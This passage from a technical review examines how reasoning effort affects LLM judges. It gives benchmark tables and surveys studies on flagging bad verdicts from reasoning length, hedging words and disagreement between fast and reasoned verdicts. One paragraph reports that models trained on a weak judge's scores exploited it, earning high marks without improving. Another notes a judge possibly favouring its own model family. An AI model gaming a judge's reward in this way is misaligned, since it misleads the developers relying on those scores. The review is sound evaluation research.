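| Sol | Low | 95.8 | 65.9 | 65.2 | 86.8 | 78.4 |
| Sol | Medium | 96.8 | 64.1 | 68.1 | 91.3 | 80.1 |
| Sol | Maximum | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 | 82.0 |
| Terra | None | 93.3 | 65.2 | 67.6 | 82.8 | 77.2 |
| Terra | Low | 94.9 | 66.0 | 61.3 | 80.0 | 75.6 |
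| Terra | Medium | 94.9 | 67.4 | 59.6 | 82.9 | 76.2 |
| Terra | Maximum | 97.6 | 62.0 | 69.2 | 94.8 | 80.9 |
| Luna | None | 90.4 | 58.9 | 53.6 | 81.2 | 71.0 |
| Luna | Low | 94.9 | 54.0 | 46.4 | 87.0 | 70.6 |
| Luna | Medium | 95.6 | 57.3 | 47.6 | 84.6 | 71.3 |
| Luna | Maximum | 97.7 | 58.9 | 52.8 | 93.3 | 75.7 |

All three judges score higher with maximum reasoning effort than with no reasoning, by 7.2 points for Sol, 3.7 for Terra and 4.7 for Luna. Most of the gain comes from judging whether a step completed a subgoal. Without that question, Sol's average rises by only 0.7 points. Sol judged completion unusually poorly without reasoning, and did worse than the much cheaper Luna. As with Qwen2.5-7B, the large gain partly reflects how poorly the judge did without reasoning.

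A small amount of reasoning was sometimes worse than none. Terra's average fell from 77.2 with no reasoning to 75.6 at low effort, and didn't exceed 77.2 until the second-highest effort level. On progress, all three judges lost between four and seven points at low effort. The researchers suggest that a small allowance cuts the written reasoning short, while a model that answers directly relies on computation inside the network, which isn't interrupted.

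This explanation is plausible because, at low effort, Sol wrote only about 640 more tokens per recording than with no reasoning, or roughly a dozen per step. But the researchers didn't test it, and low effort improved Sol's average.

Feasibility is the clearest case of a judgment that gets worse with more reasoning. Between no reasoning and maximum effort, Sol lost 5.6 points and Terra lost 3.2, although Terra first improved at medium effort. Human annotators marked 15.3% of steps as infeasible. Sol marked a smaller share without reasoning, and a still smaller one at maximum effort. The researchers conclude that the judges overestimate what is feasible when they reason more. They also note that the question can be ambiguous, because an option that seems missing may be in a menu the agent hasn't opened. A judge that reasons longer may think of more ways the agent could still succeed.

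Part of the decline could come from the scoring. A judge's verdict on feasibility counts only when the judge has identified the subgoal correctly. This happens more often at high effort, so high effort adds steps to the score. If the added steps are harder, the score will fall even if no verdict changes. The researchers also ran each judge only once. In early tests, the average score varied by no more than 0.6 points between runs, but the feasibility score probably varies more because infeasible steps are uncommon.

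### Other tests of frontier judges

In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), higher effort helped a judge that checked answers requiring several steps of reasoning. Its agreement with human labels was 97.9% at low effort, 98.0% at medium and 99.1% at high. Going from medium to high effort cut its disagreements by more than half.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) found that extra effort made no overall difference to the accuracy of one of the judges it tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model marked 200 olympiad proofs against reference solutions, and its pass-or-fail verdicts matched the human ones 84% of the time at both its default and its high setting. The high setting used four times as many tokens and changed ten verdicts, five to match the human verdict and five to differ from it.

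On a different sample of 200 proofs, the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at its highest setting. Failing every proof would have scored 71.5% on Gemini's sample, so GPT-OSS may have had almost no ability to mark proofs at minimal effort. Reasoning effort can therefore matter a great deal for one model and not at all for another, even on the same task. GPT-OSS's score ranged from 82.9% to 87.5% over four identical runs, so small differences between single runs mean little here.

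Lower effort also made little difference when Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten recent models as judges with reference answers. All the judges agreed on most items, so the informative results come from the 47 ambiguous items, whose labels the researchers settled by hand. Accuracy on these was 64.2% at default effort and 64.5% at low effort. Changing the effort altered 13.5% of the verdicts, but roughly as many became correct as became incorrect. Changing the model altered 36.5% of them, and accuracy ranged from 33.7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 81.4% for GPT-OSS-120B.

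Almost all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were wrong answers that it accepted as correct, at both the lower and the higher level of reasoning effort. Another Gemini model had written the answers, so the judge may have favoured its own family.

The value of reasoning effort can also depend on how the developer divides up the task. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a two-stage judge looked for omissions in clinical notes. Its score for telling complete notes from incomplete ones was 0.828 without reasoning and 0.813 at medium effort, where 0.5 is chance. With 38 pairs, that difference is negligible. A three-stage version needed medium effort because it had to use a middle label, "partial", as well as the two extremes.

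More reasoning effort can make a judge's ratings less stable. A study in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support Systems* (2025) had GPT-5 rate ideas under prompts that pushed it to be lenient or strict. The agreement rate, averaged over all the prompts, was 64% at minimal effort, 40% at low and 32% at high. Because this rate measures stability, the drop doesn't show that the ratings became less accurate.

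However, an effort setting doesn't guarantee any reasoning. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 forced choices between two options. The model produced visible thinking in none of 720 responses at low effort, none at medium and 24 at high. Comparing low and medium effort on such items would mostly mean comparing two sets of fast verdicts.

### How far the results from small judges carry over

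The effect of size is easiest to isolate among the Qwen3 models, because they belong to one family and each study gives them all the same prompts. Even there, the larger models may also have been trained differently. Comparisons between families can't separate the effect of a model's design from the effect of what its developer trained it to do.

How a judge is trained to reason also matters. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained judges based on Qwen3-8B to imitate a stronger judge's reasoning at different levels of effort, then used them to train other models. The judge that learned from low-effort reasoning was easier to exploit, as models trained on its scores earned high marks without improving to match. The researchers had kept only examples on which the stronger judge reached the same verdict at low and high effort, so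 differing verdicts in the training data didn't cause the difference.

In Laddha and colleagues' tests, random sampling could explain some of the 1.5-point losses of the larger Qwen3 models, but not the losses of Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B. The mismatched prompts could have contributed to all of these losses.

The accuracy losses of judges with 8 to 14 billion parameters therefore don't reliably predict how reasoning affects frontier judges. Sol gained the most in *OSWorld-Pro*, although it should have lost the most if size itself made reasoning harmful. The finding that reasoning adds little when a capable judge has a reference answer does seem to carry over. Extra effort was mostly neutral rather than harmful in the tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro and of Vaugrante and Hagendorff's ten models.

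Both of those tests compared some reasoning with more reasoning, so they don't show whether verdicts without reasoning would have been as good. To find out, a developer would have to test the judge with reasoning fully off, on items like those it will judge. Overall accuracy can also hide losses on individual items. On ordinary tasks, *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that higher effort often failed where lower effort had succeeded, even when it raised the total score. Starting at the lowest effort and increasing it only after a confirmed failure did as well as always using the highest. A judge usually can't follow that strategy, because nothing confirms when its first verdict is wrong.

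## Spotting a spoiled verdict from length and hedging

A developer with no outside check on a judge's verdict can still search the judge's reasoning for warning signs. The usual proposal is to flag a verdict for a second look if the reasoning is unusually long or full of hesitation words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Developers already monitor problem-solving models this way. *TrigReason* (2026), a system that pairs a small reasoning model with a large one, uses a list of hesitation phrases to detect when the small model is stuck. Its developers compiled the list from 960 pieces of reasoning about competition mathematics.

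Most research on length and hedging tests whether they predict a wrong answer, not whether reasoning made the answer wrong. On RM-Bench, Wu and colleagues' 8B judge gave about 955 wrong verdicts after reasoning. Reasoning had spoiled a correct fast verdict in 331 of those cases, and in the other 624 the fast verdict was wrong too. So even if a flag marked every wrong verdict and no others, only 35% of the verdicts it marked would be spoiled ones. A researcher needs the fast verdict to tell the two kinds of error apart, and no published study appears to test whether length or hesitation words predict spoiled verdicts.

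### Length and accuracy in ThinknCheck

The best evidence on reasoning length in a judge comes from a small model that checks claims. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters to read a document and a claim, write a short rationale, and then decide whether the document supports the claim. They sorted its verdicts on a test set of 29,300 claims into ten equal groups by the length of the reasoning. For each group they calculated balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims the model accepted and the share of unsupported claims it rejected.

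Accuracy was highest when the reasoning was of medium length and lower when it was very short or very long. With very short reasoning, the model accepted too many claims, often because a claim reused the document's words. With very long reasoning, it was too cautious and rejected claims that the document supported. Laddha and colleagues found a pattern in fast verdicts similar to the one for short reasoning, with 60–65% of their three best judges' errors coming from accepting a wrong answer. Flagging long reasoning would miss these wrongly accepted answers.

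Rao and colleagues warn that length is not the cause, because harder claims and claims that draw on more evidence also get longer reasoning. They treat recall exceeding precision as a sign of over-acceptance, but this happens whenever false acceptances outnumber false rejections. A group with many unsupported claims gives the model more chances to accept one wrongly, so the mix of claims could produce the pattern even if the model were equally cautious at every length.

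The inverted U also doesn't show that long reasoning spoiled any verdicts. Rao and colleagues trained a version of the model to answer without reasoning, and its balanced accuracy was 57.5%, compared with 78.1% for ThinknCheck. With a gap that large, reasoning may have helped even in the group where it ran longest. Sorting the non-reasoning version's verdicts into the same ten groups would show whether it did.

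### Length as a sign of error

Researchers have tested length more on ordinary questions, as a sign of a model's uncertainty. Three studies use AUROC to measure how well longer reasoning picks out wrong answers. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) used ten sets of mostly knowledge questions. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) tested seven models on three multiple-choice sets. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested eight models on open-ended mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

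| Study | Questions | AUROC of length |
|---|---|---|
| Devic and colleagues, OpenThinker2-32B | Ten sets, mostly knowledge | 0.73 on average (0.62 to 0.81) |
| Pandey and colleagues | Multiple choice | 0.70 on average |
| Althoubi | Open-ended mathematics | 0.76 to 0.97 |
| Althoubi | Multiple choice | 0.52 to 0.80 |

A judge that picks between two answers is in effect taking a multiple-choice test with two options, so the lower scores are the better guide. Althoubi also shows that guessing limits any such signal, since nothing in a model's output separates a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Suppose a judge knows the right verdict on some pairs and guesses on the rest, with overall accuracy a. For two options, his formula simplifies to

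highest possible AUROC = (3a − 1) / 2a.

A judge that is right 75% of the time can't do better than 0.83, and one that is right 60% of the time can't do better than 0.67.

Length also predicts accuracy only in some conditions. In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) found that length helped predict whether an answer was correct on a set of mathematics problems where accuracy was about 70%, but not on Humanity's Last Exam, where accuracy was about 9%. In Althoubi's tests, the AUROC of length fell by 0.08 to 0.22 when he moved from his initial mathematics set to other sets. A developer who sets a length threshold on one kind of item therefore can't assume that it will work on another.

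Averages can make reasoning length look like a better sign of error than it is. In *U-Space* (2026), the median length was 1.3 to 4.8 times as high for wrong answers as for right ones, depending on the benchmark. But the two ranges overlapped so much that length was a poor guide to whether any single answer was right.

### Comparing attempts at the same item

Hard items tend to produce both longer reasoning and more errors, so length can predict errors without causing them. Researchers can remove this confound by comparing items of equal difficulty or, better, long and short attempts at the same item. Harder items don't always produce longer reasoning, since the translation evaluators described earlier reasoned for about the same time regardless of translation quality.

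Devic and colleagues took the first approach with 10,000 mathematics questions that GPT-4o had graded for difficulty. Length still predicted errors better than chance within each level. However, two questions that GPT-4o puts at the same level may differ a good deal in difficulty for another model.

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared attempts at the same item by six reasoning models. Successful attempts had shorter reasoning than failed ones on visual puzzles and on questions that test intuitive reasoning, by about 28% on the intuitive questions. On a third task, about relations between things, successful attempts were longer when Wang analysed the models alone and shorter when the analysis included human participants, but each model made only five to eight errors on this task.

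So length seems to carry some information beyond difficulty. But each model attempted each item only once, so Wang was comparing different models on the same puzzle. A developer would need to collect many reasoned verdicts from one judge on each item and check whether the longer ones are wrong more often.

Even that test wouldn't show that the extra length caused the error, because a model that goes wrong early may write more while it tries to recover. Deliberately changing the length is more informative. *Stop Overthinking* (Liu and Li, 2026) did this with Rank-K, a reranker that reasons about a list of passages before ordering them. Rank-K was trained on its own shorter responses that ranked passages at least as well as its average response. Its output shrank by 34–37%, while average ranking quality changed by only 0.2 points on the 100-point NDCG@10 scale. On one test set, quality also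 stayed at about 64 while the average response grew from 835 to 5,131 tokens. The extra reasoning therefore had little effect on quality in this judge-like task, though it used many more tokens.

### Hesitation words

Liu and Li also found that Rank-K's longer responses often repeated essentially the same ranking after a remark about needing to check something, without adding new evidence. On average, 21% of the rankings in a response came after the last new one, and 29% of the distinct rankings appeared more than once. A flag for hesitation words would mark many of these responses even though the rechecking had not changed the ranking.

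Rechecking an answer can also make a model less accurate. In *ELAIPBENCH*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions about AI research papers, and reasoning usually lowered accuracy. About half of the reasoning models' text was self-checking, which typically began with "Wait" or "Alternatively". In over half of the wrong answers that Dai and colleagues sampled, the model had first reached the correct answer and then overturned it.

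Dai and colleagues come closest to documenting a spoiled verdict, but they don't show that hesitation words can identify one. They sampled only wrong answers, so they can't tell how often the same kind of checking corrected a wrong answer or left a correct one unchanged. If self-checking makes up half of a typical response, a developer can learn very little from its presence.

Several studies have tested whether hedging predicts errors, mostly in models that answer questions. Pandey and colleagues divided the number of hedging expressions, such as "maybe" and "not sure", by the number of checking expressions plus one:

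hedge-to-verify ratio = hedges / (checks + 1).

The idea is that doubt matters less when the model goes on to check its work. This ratio had an average AUROC of 0.75, somewhat better than length, and combining it with the model's stated confidence raised the average to 0.79.

The absence of hedging predicted a right answer better than its presence predicted a wrong one. Answers with no hedging in the reasoning were right 96.1% of the time, but they made up only a quarter of all answers. Pandey and colleagues' overall results imply that answers with at least some hedging were still right about three quarters of the time. The share of answers without hedging varied from 0.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 53.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Google and Anthropic release only summaries of these models' reasoning, so a rule based on hedging depends partly on how each company writes them.

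A count of hedges may also just reflect length, since longer texts contain more of every common word. In Althoubi's tests, the number of hedges predicted Qwen3-8B's errors on mathematics with an AUROC of 0.81. Once he removed the part that length could explain, the AUROC fell to 0.47, no better than chance. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) reports the same problem with a popular confidence score based on token probabilities, which carried no information about correctness once length was accounted for.

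Wang's results give more support to hedging as a sign of error. For reasoning of similar length on the same visual puzzle, wrong attempts contained 0.43 more hesitation markers per 1,000 characters than right ones. On the relational task, however, wrong attempts differed from right ones by repeating themselves more. Wording may help identify wrong answers, but the features to look for depend on the task.

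The word "wait" is a particularly unreliable sign of a spoiled verdict. *Oops, Wait* (2026) found it in both correct and incorrect reasoning, sometimes before the model's probability for the answer jumped and sometimes after. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), it was still one of the most common markers after the model had settled on its answer. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made "wait" less likely to precede a real revision, so a threshold based on the word may need to change with each version of a judge.

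Models can also be wrong without hedging. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined the wording of final answers and found no hedge in 75.3% of the wrong ones. Hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56.

The test closest to judging comes from *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, in which Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had four models label what teachers said in mathematics lessons, for example as restating a student's idea or pressing for reasoning. The models gave a short reason for each label. Reasons for wrong labels contained more tentative words, such as "might" and "could", and were longer for most kinds of label. A program trained on the words in 24,190 of these reasons used the rest to classify their labels as right or wrong with 81% accuracy.

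But the reasons justified the labels rather than recording how the model reached them, so this is weak evidence about reasoning that comes before a verdict. The program also used every word, including task-specific ones such as "verbatim", which was a sign that the model had correctly labelled a restatement. Hedging alone would presumably have done worse.

### Why most flagged verdicts would be fine

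Spoiled verdicts are uncommon, so even a fairly good flag will mostly mark verdicts that reasoning didn't spoil. Suppose reasoning spoils 3% of a judge's verdicts, and a flag catches 60% of these but also marks 20% of the unspoiled ones. Out of 10,000 verdicts, 300 are spoiled and the flag catches 180. It also marks 1,940 of the other 9,700. Only 180 of the 2,120 flagged verdicts, or about 8.5%, are spoiled.

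In general, if s is the share of verdicts that reasoning spoils, t the share of those that the flag catches, and f the share of the rest that it marks,

share of flags that are right = st / (st + (1 − s)f).

For the flag in the example to be right half the time, f would have to fall from 20% to below 2%.

The example assumes a fairly good flag. Catching 60% while wrongly marking 20% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.78, if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. That is near the top of the range for length on multiple-choice questions, and that range is for finding wrong answers in general, not spoiled verdicts specifically.

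Spoiled verdicts may also be rarer than 3%. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests of recent models with reference answers, 96.5% of verdicts at the default reasoning effort were right, so reasoning can't have spoiled more than 3.5%. If it spoiled about a third of the wrong ones, as on RM-Bench, that would be about 1.2% of all verdicts, and about 3.5% of the verdicts caught by the same flag would be spoiled.

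Ahtisham and colleagues' program reached 81% accuracy, but their figures imply that roughly half of the labels in their test were wrong. If only 3% had been wrong, only 10–14% of the labels the program marked as wrong would actually have been wrong.

A flag can still be worth using when checking a verdict takes little effort compared with the harm a mistake would do. In the example, a person who checks flagged verdicts finds a spoiled one about every 12 checks, compared with every 33 when checking at random. The flag could help with auditing a judge, or with choosing which verdicts a human should review when each one has serious consequences.

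Letting a second judge overrule the first is riskier. The second judge may correct some of the 180 spoiled verdicts in the example, but it may also spoil some of the 1,940 good ones. If all the flagged verdicts other than the 180 are right, the second judge must be right on about 91.5% of the flagged items to break even, and those items are likely to be harder than average.

Reverting to the fast verdict whenever the flag appears could easily lower accuracy. In Wu and colleagues' RM-Bench results, reasoning corrected about 952 fast verdicts and spoiled 331. If the flag caught 60% of the spoiled verdicts, reverting would help only if the flag marked fewer than 21% of the corrected ones. That may be hard to achieve, because a judge also changes its verdict when it corrects a mistake, and its reasoning may then be just as long and hedged.

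Althoubi's results are another reason to be cautious about acting on these signals. He sampled eight answers to each question and used length, hedging and other signs of confidence to give some answers more weight in a vote. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and question set was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighting rarely changed the result, and when it did, it was right only 56.3% of the time.

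### Disagreement between fast and reasoned verdicts

A simpler approach is to get a fast verdict as well and flag the item when the two verdicts differ. When a judge chooses between two answers, this flags every spoiled verdict by definition, but also every verdict that reasoning corrected. The table compares this approach with the hypothetical flag from the example, using Wu and colleagues' counts for RM-Bench.

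| | Hypothetical length or hedging flag | Disagreement between modes |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts flagged, out of 7,962 | 1,725 (22%) | 1,283 (16%) |
| Spoiled verdicts caught, out of 331 | 199 | 331 |
| Share of flags that are right | 11.5% | 25.8% |

Checking whether a fast verdict disagrees with the reasoned one catches more spoiled verdicts than length and hedging do, with fewer flags, and the fast verdict takes little extra compute. Models that always reason can't give a fast verdict, so the only options for them are to look for signs in the reasoning or compare repeated reasoned verdicts.

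When the fast and reasoned verdicts disagreed, the reasoned one was right 74% of the time, so a developer with no other evidence should keep it. A third opinion would have to be right on more than 74% of the disputed items to improve on that, a much easier target than the 91.5% in the earlier example. The earlier RM-Bench counts suggest that the fast judge's confidence helps little in choosing between the two verdicts. Some disagreements are just random variation, which repeated fast verdicts can reveal.

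Length and hedging might be more useful as a second step, applied only to the disagreements. If the hypothetical flag worked equally well there, about half of the verdicts it marked would be spoiled, up from a quarter. But it would have to distinguish spoiled verdicts from corrected ones, and nobody seems to have tested whether length or hedging can do this.

Disagreement also can't reveal the 624 errors on RM-Bench that the fast and reasoned verdicts shared. Using stronger judges may not help with the most confident errors either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the median verdict of three stronger judges repeated 82 of JEV's 83 such errors.
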